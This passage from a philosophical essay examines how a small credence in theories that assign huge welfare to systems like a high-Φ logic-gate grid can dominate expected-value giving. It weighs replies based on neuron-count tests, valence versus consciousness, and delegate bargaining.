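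### When a small credence dominates

Suppose the donor has a credence of 1% in a theory on which some system has a million times a human's welfare at stake, and thinks it has none otherwise. The system might be a huge grid of inactive logic gates with a very high Φ, on the assumption that welfare rises in proportion to Φ. Its expected value is

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 humans.

The donor should then help the grid rather than 9,999 people, despite being 99% sure that it feels nothing.

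Using a human unit doesn't prevent this, because it places no limit on how much welfare a theory can assign to anything else. It does rule out the reverse result, in which a small credence that human pain is a million times worse than it seems makes every other being negligible.

The donor could reply that 1% is too high. But the credence would have to be less than one in a million to bring the grid below one human, and it is hard to be that confident about anything in this field. The credences would also have to fall faster than the claimed welfare rises. Suppose they fall only at the same rate, so that the donor gives a credence of 1% to a million times human welfare, 0.1% to ten million times, 0.01% to a hundred million times, and so on. Each possibility adds another 10,000 humans, so the total has no limit.

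Some extreme theories can be rejected because of what they imply about people. Tomasik considers the idea that moral weight rises exponentially with the number of neurons. Someone with 0.00001% more neurons than everyone else, or about 8,500 extra, would then outweigh all other humans combined. Few people could believe this about their neighbours, and if the theory is about how intensely people feel, it conflicts with what they report. This test is less useful against the grid, because a theory can imply that all humans have similar amounts of welfare and still imply that a system unlike any human has an enormous amount.

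A better reply to the grid separates consciousness from valence. McClelland argues that researchers can sometimes rule out a kind of experience without knowing whether a being is conscious. Sharks, for example, lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so they don't experience colour whether or not they are conscious. If nothing in the grid would feel good or bad even if it were conscious, then its welfare is zero on hedonism, however high its Φ. The donor therefore has to multiply their 1% credence in the theory of consciousness by the probability that the grid has any valence at all, and by the probability that the intensity of that valence rises with Φ. If those two probabilities are 1% and 10%, the expected value falls from 10,000 humans to 10. The grid still outweighs nine people, and a grid a thousand times larger could outweigh thousands.

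Bargaining limits the problem more reliably. A delegate with a credence of 1% starts with 1% of the money and can get more only by offering the other delegates something they want. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of someone who is almost certain that a religion is false, but according to that religion, saving one soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life. Maximizing expected value could lead this person to spend all their donations on converting people, while bargaining would not.

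They count this as an advantage, but acknowledge that philosophers still disagree about whether it is a mistake to let tiny probabilities of enormous value determine a choice. The drawback of the limit is that it ignores how much is at stake. If the grid's delegate has nothing to trade, the grid gets 1% of the money whether its suffering would equal that of ten humans or ten million.
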